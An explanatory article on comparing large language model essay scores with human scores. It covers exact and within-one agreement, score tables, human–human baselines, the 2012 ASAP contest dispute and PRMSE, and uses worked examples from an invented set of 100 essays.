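# Exact and within-range agreement between LLM and human essay scores, and why they can tell different stories

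## What is compared when model scores are checked against human scores

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to score student writing as a human rater would. It began with Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted raters' scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems used richer features and better statistics, but developers still had to train them on essays that people had already scored, often hundreds for each essay question. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, made that step optional. They are trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions, so a teacher can paste in marking guidelines and an essay and get a score back. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies of LLM scoring,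 of which 3 are from 2023, 31 from 2024 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025.

Those studies all reported how well the model's scores matched human ones, but they did not all use the same measure. In *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (Tate et al., 2024), an early test of ChatGPT, the model gave the same score as the human on about 40% of one batch of essays and came within one point on 89%. A school that saw only the first figure could easily reach the opposite decision from a school that saw only the second.

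### Rubrics, scales and traits

A rating scale is the set of scores a rater may award, and a rubric is the written description of what an essay must show to earn each score. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, used a fairly typical rubric with a scale from 0 to 4, taken from a story-writing task for American pupils in grades 6 to 8. A well-developed narrative earns a 4, a complete one a 3, an incomplete or oversimplified one a 2, and evidence of an attempt a 1. Blank, copied, illegible or off-topic work gets a 0. Under each score from 1 to 4, the rubric lists eight or nine finer points on features such as the order of events, dialogue, word choice, the ending and errors.

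Scoring with such a rubric is holistic. The rater weighs everything together and gives the essay one score, choosing the level whose description fits best even if the essay lacks some of the listed features. Trait scoring, which many papers call analytic scoring, gives each aspect of the essay its own score. In ELLIPSE, a public collection of about 6,500 essays by learners of English, each essay has six scores, for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions, each from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested models on ELLIPSE and on ASAP 2.0, whose 24,728 essays by American school students each have a single holistic score from 1 to 6.

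An essay scored on six traits gives six comparisons, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Kucia and colleagues, for example, found that models often marked grammar and conventions far more harshly than people did. A single agreement figure for a trait-scored test is therefore an average across different traits. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected, 37 used trait rubrics and 26 used holistic ones.

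### Asking a model for a score

Scoring prompts, the instructions a model receives, differ a good deal. Kucia and colleagues tried a short and a long version. For the holistic essays, the short one addressed the model as an expert essay grader, gave the lowest and highest possible scores, and asked for a rating. The long one added the full rubric. Tate and colleagues' prompt fell in between. It told ChatGPT to pretend to be a secondary school teacher and described at length what an essay worth a 6 looks like, but did not describe the other five levels. Xiong and colleagues' most elaborate prompt had seven parts, including the text the pupils had read, the writing task, the rubric and a worked example at each score point. It required the model to give its evidence and reasoning before the score.

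These differences change the scores. Xiong and colleagues gave one model the same 500 grade 8 essays under six different prompts, and it matched the human score exactly on 45% to 79% of the essays, depending on the prompt. A longer prompt is not always better. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models Kucia and colleagues tested, scored ASAP 2.0 essays an average of 0.39 points below the human raters with the short prompt and 0.05 below with the full rubric. On the six ELLIPSE traits, its average shortfall grew from 0.66 with the short prompt to 0.83 with the full rubric.

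LLM scores also vary by chance. An LLM usually chooses its words with some randomness, which users can reduce through a setting called temperature, so the same essay may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Tate and colleagues had two models, in the versions available in March 2023, score 30 essays repeatedly. GPT-4 repeated its own score a little over 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60 to 66%, depending on the temperature. An agreement figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, and it may shift a little if someone runs the same test again.

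### Score pairs, and what they leave out

Whatever the prompt, researchers compare two numbers for each essay, the model's score and a human reference score. The reference score may be a single rater's score, an average of several raters' scores, or a score that raters agreed on after discussion. The two numbers form a score pair. Researchers calculate every agreement measure from a list of these pairs, without using the essay, the rubric or any reasons the model gave.

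Agreement differs from validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users intend it to measure. A pair of scores records what the human and the model each awarded, but not why, so a model that responds mainly to length will match the human raters wherever the longer essays also happen to be the better ones. The match shows that the model can predict human scores on essays like these, but showing that it bases those predictions on the qualities named in the rubric requires other evidence.

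Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, note that markers of a ten-word spelling test will agree almost perfectly, but their scores will still be a poor measure of how well a pupil writes. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, points out that designers of trained scoring systems can bring their marks closer to human marks by including response length as a feature, even though length is irrelevant to what the test is meant to assess. Nobody explicitly makes that choice for a general-purpose LLM, so researchers have to find out what drives its marks. ThePrint reported that in a Cambridge-led study of 761 undergraduate psychology essays, recent models tended to give higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex vocabulary and sentence structure.

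### One hundred essays and four scorers

An invented data set of 100 essays, each with one holistic score from 1 to 6, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The human reference scores cluster symmetrically around the middle of the scale: 5 essays have a 1, 15 a 2, 30 a 3, 30 a 4, 15 a 5 and 5 a 6. Their mean is 3.5. Ten essays lie 2.5 points from the mean, thirty lie 1.5 points away and sixty lie 0.5 points away, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (10 × 6.25 + 30 × 2.25 + 60 × 0.25) / 100 = 1.45.

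Four imaginary models score the same essays.

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Compressed scorer gives | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harsh scorer gives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Erratic scorer gives | 1 | 2 (9 essays) or 4 (6 essays) | 3 (24) or 5 (6) | 4 (24) or 2 (6) | 5 (9) or 3 (6) | 6 |
| Constant scorer gives | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

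The compressed scorer only distinguishes the lower half of the essays from the upper half. The harsh scorer gives each essay one point less than the human score, with a minimum of 1. The erratic scorer matches the human score on 76 essays and misses it by two points on the other 24, half of them too high and half too low. The constant scorer gives every essay a 4, regardless of its content.

Two of these scorers exaggerate what real models do. The University of Cambridge, in its account of the psychology study, described the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, saying that each "assigns middling marks to all submissions" and is least accurate on the best and worst work. Harsh scoring is also common. All five models that Kucia and colleagues tested scored below the human reference on average, in all three essay collections and with both prompts. The erratic scorer is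 harder to match to a published case, but a teacher who has seen a good model badly misjudge an occasional essay will recognise it. The constant scorer is included as a baseline, because any useful measure should rank it last or close to last.

### Reading a score table

A score table, which machine-learning papers call a confusion matrix, makes the 100 pairs easier to take in by counting how many essays received each combination of human and model score. Here is the table for the compressed scorer, with human scores down the side and model scores along the top.

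| Human ↓ / Model → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | **0** | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | **0** | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | **0** | 5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The bold cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right hold the 60 essays that received identical scores from the human and the model. The cells on either side of the diagonal hold the one-point misses. These are 15 essays that the human scored 2 and the model scored 3, and 15 that the human scored 5 and the model scored 4. The remaining 10 essays are two columns away from the diagonal. The Hechinger Report coloured the diagonal green and the one-point misses yellow when it printed the score table for the largest batch in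 the ChatGPT study, which makes it easy to see where most of the essays fall.

Side matters as well as distance. With the human scores in the rows, a count to the right of the diagonal is an essay that the model scored too high, and a count to the left is one it scored too low. In this table the errors on the right all belong to weak essays and the errors on the left all belong to strong ones. (Some authors put the model in the rows, which swaps the two sides, so it pays to read the labels first.)

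The totals along the edges are the margins. The right-hand column gives the distribution of the human scores, and the bottom row gives the distribution of the model's scores. The compressed scorer is easy to spot from its bottom row because it uses only two of the six possible scores. But margins count only how often each score appears, not which essays receive it. The erratic scorer's upward and downward errors cancel out, so it awards each score exactly as often as the human did and would look perfect to anyone who compared only the two distributions.

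Real tables are messier but can be read the same way. One of the tables Xiong and colleagues publish is for a prompt that asked the model to reason in steps before scoring 500 grade 6 essays on the 0–4 scale. The model's score matched the human score on 188 essays (38%), which lie on the diagonal. The human raters gave a 2 to 100 essays, while the model gave it to 282. The model never gave a 4, although the humans gave that score to 100 essays, and it gave 90 of those a 2. It also gave a 1 to 57 of the 100 essays that the humans scored 0. A reader who saw only the 38% agreement rate would not know that the model never used the top of the scale.

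Suppose a school has to choose one of the four imaginary models to score its practice essays. The compressed scorer is never more than two points out, but it gives the best essay of the year the same 4 as one that is slightly above average. The harsh scorer marks nearly every essay one point too low. The erratic scorer gives about three pupils in four the right score, but no pupil can tell whether their own score is right. The constant scorer gives every essay a 4, which costs nothing and is sometimes correct.

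## Choosing the human reference score and the human–human baseline

The invented set of 100 essays came with one column of human scores. A school testing a model on its own essays has to produce the human scores first, and how it does so can change the agreement figure a good deal even though the model's scores stay the same.

### Ways of producing a reference score

The simplest reference score is a single rater's score. It is cheap, but it reflects that rater's habits and mistakes. Testing programmes often have two people score each essay independently, then take the mean, the sum or the higher of the two scores. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, describes the standard practice as adding the scores if they are identical or one point apart, and having one or two supervisors reread the essay if the gap is wider.

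British exam boards rely more on seniority. They check examiners with answers that senior examiners have already marked, and they treat the senior mark as "definitive". Sometimes two examiners mark the same long answer without seeing each other's marks. Some boards then keep the higher mark unless the gap is too wide, while others keep the senior examiner's, as Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira explain in *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for Ofqual. Universities often record a moderated mark, which a department has confirmed or changed after a colleague checked some of the marking. This mark counts towards the student's degree, but it doesn't show how far two markers would have differed.

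A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a rater could fairly give each of four essays either a 3 or a 4. Two raters score the essays, and each of the four possible pairs of scores occurs once. A model gives all four essays a 4.

| Reference score | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Model's exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Rater B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
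| Mean, not rounded | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 25% |
| Mean, halves rounded up | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| Mean, halves rounded down | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Higher of the two | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 75% |

The model's exact agreement runs from 25% to 75%, and its scores never change. Its agreement within one point is 100% in every row.

The unrounded mean does badly here only because a model that gives whole numbers can never match a 3.5. It is still the best estimate in the table of the average score a large panel of raters would give, so it suits measures based on the size of the error, such as the average gap. Exact agreement needs a reference on the same scale as the model's scores, so it needs a stated rule for rounding half points. Otherwise, software can choose the rule without anyone noticing. Python's built-in rounding sends halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes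 4.

### How often two people agree

If a model matches the human score on 60% of essays, it may be as good as a second rater or much worse, depending on how often two human raters would match. The human–human baseline measures this as the agreement between two raters who scored the same essays independently.

Suppose the human scores in the invented set all came from one rater, and a second rater scores the same 100 essays. She gives the same score to 60, one point more to 20 and one point less to 20, and she uses each score as often as the first rater did. The baseline for exact agreement is 60%. The compressed scorer equals this baseline, matching the first rater on 60 essays, and the erratic scorer exceeds it, matching on 76. But the two raters are never more than one point apart, whereas the erratic scorer is two points off on 24 essays. A school that compared only exact agreement would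 conclude that the erratic scorer was better than a person. The baseline has to use the same metric as the model's figure, and it is worth calculating baselines for more than one metric.

It also has to come from the same essays and the same scale. Two raters who choose from six scores will match more often than two who choose from thirty, even if they are equally careful. Some tasks are also harder to score consistently than others. In the essays from the 2012 contest described below, the correlation between two human raters ran from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the writing task. (A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and 1 is a perfect match.)

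A review of international studies by Rhead and colleagues offers a rough guide. For questions worth about six marks, including essays, exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark ranged from 87% to 98%.

The evidence on university essays is older and more scattered. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the Cambridge-led psychology study, collects several earlier findings. In a 1997 study of UK psychology degrees, correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and were lower on optional ones. In a 1990 study of university exam answers, correlations between markers who could not see each other's marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

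Corsi and colleagues had to borrow these figures because each essay in their own collection carried a single moderated mark. This is a real weakness, because a model's correlation could fall within the range from 0.47 to 0.93 even if the model were far less consistent than the people who marked those particular essays. The best model's correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge would be poor if two Cambridge markers would have correlated at 0.9, but impressive if they would have correlated at only 0.5.

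Ofqual's figures concern whole qualifications. Rhead and colleagues used data from the summer 2017 exams in England, mainly GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18. Exam boards slip pre-marked answers, called seeds, into each examiner's workload, typically at a rate of about 5%, without identifying them to the examiner. The seeds produced about 16.2 million comparisons between an examiner's mark and the definitive mark. For every question, the researchers calculated the average difference and how much the differences varied. They combined these across all the questions in a qualification to estimate how often errors of that size would change a candidate's grade.

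The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 for every qualification. The 0.52 reflects the spacing of grade boundaries as well as marking, because a small difference in marks changes the grade more often when boundaries are close together. Rhead and colleagues also point out that some answers could legitimately receive different marks, while exam boards' systems record only one as definitive.

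The 0.52 figure is also not a baseline for a model that scores single essays. It comes from comparing examiners' marks with a senior mark, whereas a human–human baseline compares the scores of two independent raters. It also covers a whole set of exam papers, where a harsh mark on one question can cancel a generous mark on another.

### The 2012 essay-scoring contest

Judging a model's agreement with a consensus score against the agreement between two individual raters favours the model. The consensus is usually steadier than either rater because some of the raters' errors cancel out. A dispute over this kind of comparison followed the best-known test of the older, trained scoring systems.

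In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). Its collection, which predates the ASAP 2.0 essays that Kucia and colleagues used, contained 22,029 pieces of student writing from six American states, in eight sets. Nine scoring systems, most of them commercial, trained on some of these pieces and scored others. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, reported that the systems' scores were similar to human scores. The university claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release, and newspapers and magazines widely repeated the claim.

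In a critique first published in 2013, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to Shermis and Hamner measuring human reliability by comparing the two raters with each other, but measuring each machine against the "resolved" score, the final score that the state recorded. The states had produced resolved scores in different ways, so the table below gives the rule for each set next to Perelman's summary of the results. Set 2 has two rows because raters gave its essays two scores, one for content and style and one for grammar and spelling. QWK is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large misses more heavily than small ones.

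| Essay set | Resolved score | Exact: two raters | Exact: median machine | QWK: two raters | QWK: median machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of both raters | 64% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, content | First rater only | 76% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar | First rater only | 73% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher score | 72% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher score | 76% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
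| 5 | Higher score | 59% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher score | 63% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Sum of both raters | 28% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Sum, some with a third reader | 29% | 16% | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Perelman concentrated on sets 3 to 6, where the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores. He compared this to two people applying for a job as a rater. The employer checks the first applicant's scores against one existing rater's. The second applicant learns in advance that the employer will check his scores against the higher of two existing scores, so he picks the higher score whenever he hesitates between two, and he gets the job. The machines had a similar advantage, because they could learn from the resolved scores of their training essays.

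The averages fit this explanation. In set 5, the two raters' mean scores were 2.31 and 2.35, and the mean resolved score was 2.51. The machines' means fell between 2.44 and 2.54. The machines were predicting the higher of the two raters' scores, which neither rater was trying to do.

Set 2 allows a fair comparison because the first rater's score served as the reference for both the second rater and the machines. On the content score, the second rater matched the first on 76% of essays, and the best machine matched it on 70%. On grammar, the figures were 73% and 69%. Perelman took this as evidence that the human raters were more reliable, but Set 2 was only one of eight writing tasks, and he called the evidence from the contest as a whole inconclusive.

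The mismatch was a design flaw that could favour the machines or the human raters, depending on the metric. Perelman counts set 1 as a clear win for the raters on exact agreement. But the raters scored those essays from 1 to 6, while the machines had to predict a total from 2 to 12, which is harder to match exactly. On QWK, which gives credit for near misses, the median machine beat the raters in all three sets with summed scores, including set 1. The steadier reference probably helped the machines on this metric.

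Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that most of the criticism did not add up and that critics like Perelman were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said he had accepted that condition in order to test the companies' software. Perelman reported in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017) that the research team later released the raw test scores of seven of the nine systems, and that a 2016 analysis by Bennett and Zhang also found the human raters more reliable. He acknowledged that Shermis had contested the importance of the higher-score rule in a 2014 reply.

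The two sides never fully settled the dispute. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (Shermis, 2024) still describes machine QWKs of 0.60 to 0.84 as just below the human range of 0.61 to 0.85. When Shermis tried ChatGPT on the same essays, its results were inconsistent and often below the human level. Perelman was right that the original comparison was uneven, and the machines did worse on the one set without that problem.

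A fair test must compare the model with each of two raters, and the raters with each other, on the same essays. Comparing a rater with a consensus that includes that rater's own score inflates the rater's measured agreement. With three or more raters, an evaluator can avoid this by leaving one out, building the consensus from the rest, and comparing both the model and the omitted rater with it.

### Error in the human scores sets a limit

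Even a perfect model would not agree perfectly with human raters. In the example of the four borderline essays, a rater's choice between 3 and 4 was close to a coin toss, so no model could be expected to match it much more than half the time. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with any essay that a rater might have scored differently on another day. This inconsistency limits exact agreement, kappa and correlation, and it adds to the average gap.

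If raters' errors are random and about equally large, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with one rater is the square root of the correlation between two raters. The invented raters correlate at 0.86, so a perfect model would reach about 0.93. If two markers correlate at only 0.47, the bottom of the range that Corsi and colleagues cite, a perfect model would reach about 0.69. The ceiling is higher than the correlation between two raters because their scores contain two sets of errors, while a comparison between a perfect model and one rater contains only one. The human figures are therefore a benchmark but not strictly a ceiling, although Corsi and colleagues call them both.

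A model can therefore beat the human–human baseline by a wide margin simply because the raters are poor. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, showed this with simulated data in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020). They generated true scores for 10,000 imaginary responses, then added random errors of various sizes to simulate 200 human raters and 25 scoring systems.

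In one comparison, a fairly good system's scores correlated at 0.86 with the average of two raters who correlated with each other at 0.80. When the two raters correlated at only 0.40, the same system scores correlated with their average at 0.69.

Subtracting the human–human baseline made the problem worse. The system's agreement exceeded the baseline by about 0.05 for good raters and about 0.30 for poor ones, so it seemed to outperform humans most where the human scores were least trustworthy. When Loukina and colleagues ranked systems by this difference, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones that had been compared with worse raters. Rules that accept a model when its agreement is close enough to the human–human baseline have the same problem.

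Collecting more human scores helps because random errors cancel out as the number of raters grows. But few schools or testing companies could afford enough scores for a stable result, which in the simulation took at least ten extra scores per response, and more where raters agreed poorly.

### Estimating agreement with the true score

ETS researchers developed a statistical alternative called proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. It estimates how well a model predicts an essay's true score, meaning the average that the essay would get from an unlimited number of raters. Nobody can observe that average directly, but two scores per essay are enough to estimate how much error the raters make overall, and so to correct for it. The formula is:

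PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / Var(T)

M is the model's score, T is the true score, E[ ] is the average over all essays, and Var(T) is the variance of the true scores. A value of 1 means the model predicts the true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score.

The two invented raters show how the correction works. They differ by one point on 40 essays out of 100, so the average squared difference between them is 0.40. Both raters' errors contribute to that difference, so each rater's error variance is half of it, 0.20. Each rater's scores have a variance of 1.45. Taking away the 0.20 that comes from error leaves 1.25 as the variance of the true scores. (This leaves out small corrections for sample size.)

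Now suppose that a new model scores the essays independently, and that its average squared error against either rater is 0.45. Of that, 0.20 is the rater's error, so the model's own error against the true scores is 0.25. Its PRMSE is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.80. The same calculation without the correction gives 1 − 0.45/1.45, or about 0.69. (The four imaginary scorers would not work here, because their scores follow directly from the first rater's, errors included.)

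In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, the uncorrected figure for one system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Ranking the 25 systems by PRMSE also gave the right order, even when they were evaluated against raters of different quality. If all the models are evaluated against the same human scores, though, the correction does not change their order, so a school only choosing between models on one set of essays gains little from it.

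The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 essays with two independent scores each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. The other essays can have a single score if the double-scored ones are a random sample. With only 100 double-scored responses and poor raters, some estimates came out around 1.6, which is impossible for a true value and a sign that the sample is too small. The invented set of 100 essays is large enough to show the arithmetic but too small to give a reliable figure.

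PRMSE also assumes that raters' errors are random, average out to zero and do not depend on the essay. The last assumption fails if some essays are much harder to score than others, and Loukina and colleagues left open how well PRMSE would then perform. More fundamentally, a habit shared by all the raters, such as favouring long essays, does not count as error, so a model that copies it gets credit. PRMSE is also based on squared errors, so it doesn't show how many pupils would get exactly the right score, which is one reason to report it alongside other measures.

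It is also unclear how high a PRMSE needs to be. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS, in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023), found no widely accepted threshold for using a scoring model and set out to develop rules of thumb. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which reports PRMSE alongside QWK for AI graders in schools, uses a second human rater's PRMSE as the standard. In the invented set, one rater's error variance is 0.20, so a human rater's PRMSE is 1 − 0.20/1.25 = 0.84. The new model's PRMSE is 0.80, so it predicts the true scores slightly less well than another human rater would.

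## Exact and within-range agreement: what each counts and misses

Most schools will never have the hundreds of double-scored essays that PRMSE requires. They can still count how many essays the model and the human gave the same score, and how many they gave nearly the same score. Both counts are easy to make and to explain to a parent, but they can rank the same scorers very differently.

### Counting matches and near misses

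Write h for an essay's human reference score, m for its model score and N for the number of essays. Then:

Exact agreement = 100 × (number of essays where m = h) / N

Within-range agreement = 100 × (number of essays where |m − h| ≤ k) / N

Here |m − h| is the size of the gap between the two scores, whichever is higher, and k is the largest gap the evaluator accepts. On short whole-number scales, k is usually 1.

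The compressed scorer's table has 60 essays on the diagonal, 30 beside it and 10 further out, so its exact agreement is 60% and its within-one agreement is 90%. Here are the same counts for all four imaginary models and the invented second human rater.

| Scorer | Exact | Exactly one point out | Within one | Within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 60% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Harsh | 5% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
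| Erratic | 76% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Constant | 30% | 45% | 75% | 95% |
| Second human rater | 60% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

On exact agreement, the erratic scorer ranks first and the harsh scorer last, well behind a scorer that gives every essay a 4. On within-one agreement, the harsh scorer reaches 100%, the same as the second human rater, and the erratic scorer drops to third among the models. The rankings differ because the harsh scorer's 95 misses are all off by one point, so they count as within-one agreement, while the erratic scorer's 24 misses are all off by two points and do not.

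### A near tie with a scorer that reads nothing

The erratic scorer and the constant scorer have nearly the same within-one agreement, at 76% and 75%. Yet the erratic scorer gives three in four pupils the right score, while the constant scorer gives every essay a 4 regardless of its content.

The constant scorer does so well because its 4 counts as within-range agreement whenever the human gave a 3, 4 or 5. Those are half of the scores on the scale, and the human gave them to 75 of the essays. Only 30 of the 75 are exact matches, and the other 45 count because of the one-point tolerance. The erratic scorer gains nothing from the tolerance because its scores are never exactly one point off.

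On real essays, a scorer that always gives the same score can have even higher within-one-point agreement. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) shows how often two human raters used each score on 5,128 essays written for the ACT, an American college admissions test. The raters scored four traits from 1 to 6. For language use and conventions, the first rater gave a 3 to 31.9% of the essays, a 4 to 43.2% and a 5 to 13.3%. A scorer that gave every essay a 4 would have come within one point of that rater on about 88% of them. For ideas and analysis, it would have done so on about 84%.

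Before testing a model, an evaluator can use the human scores to work out the highest within-one agreement possible from giving every essay the same score. For each score on the scale, the evaluator counts the essays that received that score or one directly above or below it. The largest count, divided by the total number of essays, is the baseline. A model that barely exceeds it has given little evidence that it can judge essays.

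### What "adjacent" and "within range" can mean

Published figures are hard to compare because testing programmes and researchers use the same words for different counts. Wood and colleagues define adjacent agreement as the percentage of essays on which two scores differ by no more than one point, excluding exact matches (adjacent-only agreement). For ideas and analysis, the two human raters agreed exactly on 68.0% of essays, had adjacent scores on 31.3% and were further apart on 0.6%.

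Under this definition, the three shares must add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The same table lists 71.1%, 29.5% and 0.4% for the first rater and ACT's automated scoring engine. These add up to 101%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Adjacent-only agreement is of little use by itself. A perfect scorer would have 0%, the same as the erratic scorer, while the harsh scorer has 95%. It becomes useful when added to exact agreement to give within-one agreement.

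Other researchers, such as Xiong and colleagues, use "adjacent agreement" for the sum, so it includes exact matches. The Rhode Island education department's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*, which covers the state's school tests, uses both meanings. It defines adjacent agreement as scores that "differed by no more than one point", which, taken literally, includes identical scores. But for one grade 3 reading question, it gives 61.2% exact and 35.6% adjacent agreement. Within-one agreement can't be lower than exact agreement on the same answers, so the 35.6% must exclude exact matches. Adding the two figures gives 96.8% within-one agreement.

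"Percent agreement" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. In measurement textbooks it usually means exact agreement, as it does in Stemler's *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (2004). For the Massachusetts teacher licensing tests (MTEL), it includes both identical and adjacent scores. One MTEL result has a percent agreement of 98.7, made up of 67.4% exact and 31.3% adjacent.

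Some evaluators choose a wider range. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025), Aydın, Kışla and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores for 590 essays by learners of Turkish, on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the limit for the difference at 2.5 points, and 89 essays, or 15%, fell outside it. So the model was "within range" on about 85% of the essays, but the range covered a quarter of the scale in each direction. On a 100-mark university scale, that would be 25 marks, the difference between a bare third-class mark of 40 and a solid upper second of 65.

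Half-point scales raise a similar problem. On the ELLIPSE essays, "adjacent" could mean half a point away or a whole point away. The second definition allows twice the difference, so an evaluator has to state the tolerance in points or in steps for readers to interpret the agreement figure.

Band agreement is the percentage of essays that both scorers place in the same grade band, such as a UK degree class, regardless of how far apart their marks are. Marks of 69 and 70 usually belong to different classes, while 60 and 69 belong to the same one. The result depends heavily on where the boundaries lie. If the only boundary on the invented scale were a pass mark of 4, the compressed scorer would have 100% band agreement. With three bands of 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, it would have 60%. The erratic scorer would have 76% under either arrangement.

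When several human raters have scored each essay, an evaluator may count the model as successful if its score falls anywhere from their lowest score to their highest. This test becomes easier to pass as the raters disagree more. On a six-point scale, if two raters give an essay a 2 and a 5, the model passes with a 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a score chosen at random would pass two times in three. If both raters give it a 4, the model passes only with a 4, and a random score would pass one time in six.

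Adding raters can only widen the range, so a larger panel makes the test easier too. Within-range agreement also has no natural human baseline, because each rater who helped set the range automatically falls inside it and scores 100%. Here too, a fair baseline means leaving one rater out and checking that rater against the range set by the others.

### Why one point became the custom

The one-point tolerance makes most sense where testing programmes use it to decide whether an essay needs a third reading. ACT follows the usual practice of adding two raters' scores unless they differ by more than one point, in which case a third rater decides the result. Within-one agreement is therefore the share of essays for which two readings are enough, and the remainder is the share for which the programme must pay for a third. At the 0.6% remainder that Wood and colleagues report for ideas and analysis,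 about 31 of 5,128 essays would need a third reading.

Adding the two raters' scores also halves the effect of a one-point disagreement. A 3 and a 4 make 7, whereas agreement on either score would have given the pupil 6 or 8. On the original scale, that total is equivalent to 3.5, only half a point from either rater's score. When a teacher uses a model's score alone, there is no second score to reduce the error, so all of it goes into the pupil's result. A tolerance that works well for pairs of raters is therefore more lenient when a school applies it to a single scorer.

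Testing programmes set standards for both exact and within-range agreement. ACT requires at least 60% exact agreement and at least 95% agreement within one point. In Rhode Island, prospective raters have to match at least 70% of the approved scores on a set of ten sample answers, with no score more than one point off.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scores its reading and writing tests. An automated system scores every answer, and people score roughly a quarter of them. When two people score a short answer worth one or two points, it goes to an expert if their scores differ at all, but an essay goes to an expert only if their scores differ by more than one point.

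The stricter rule for short answers makes sense, because a one-point tolerance on a one-point question would accept everything. But Texas scores essays on two traits, and one of them, conventions, is scored from 0 to 2. Scores on that trait send an essay to the expert only if one rater gives it a 0 and the other a 2. A rater who gave every essay a 1 for conventions would never trigger an expert reading on that trait.

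### How scale length changes the figures

As the Texas example illustrates, the fewer scores a scale has, the more often two scorers will agree by luck. Suppose two scorers ignore the essays and pick at random from K scores, each equally likely. The two scores match in K of the K² possible pairs, so the expected exact agreement is K/K², or 1/K.

Within-one agreement also counts pairs of scores that are one point apart. There are K − 1 neighbouring pairs, and each can occur in two ways, depending on which scorer gives the higher score. That adds 2(K − 1) pairs, making the total K + 2(K − 1) = 3K − 2. The expected within-one agreement is therefore (3K − 2)/K². The last column of the table below shows a different strategy, in which one scorer always gives a middle score and the human scores are spread evenly over the scale.

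| Number of scores (K) | Example | Exact, both random | Within one, both random | Within one, always a middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0–2 | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 4 | 0–3 | 25% | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 0–4 | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 6 | 1–6 | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 1–10 | 10% | 28% | 30% |

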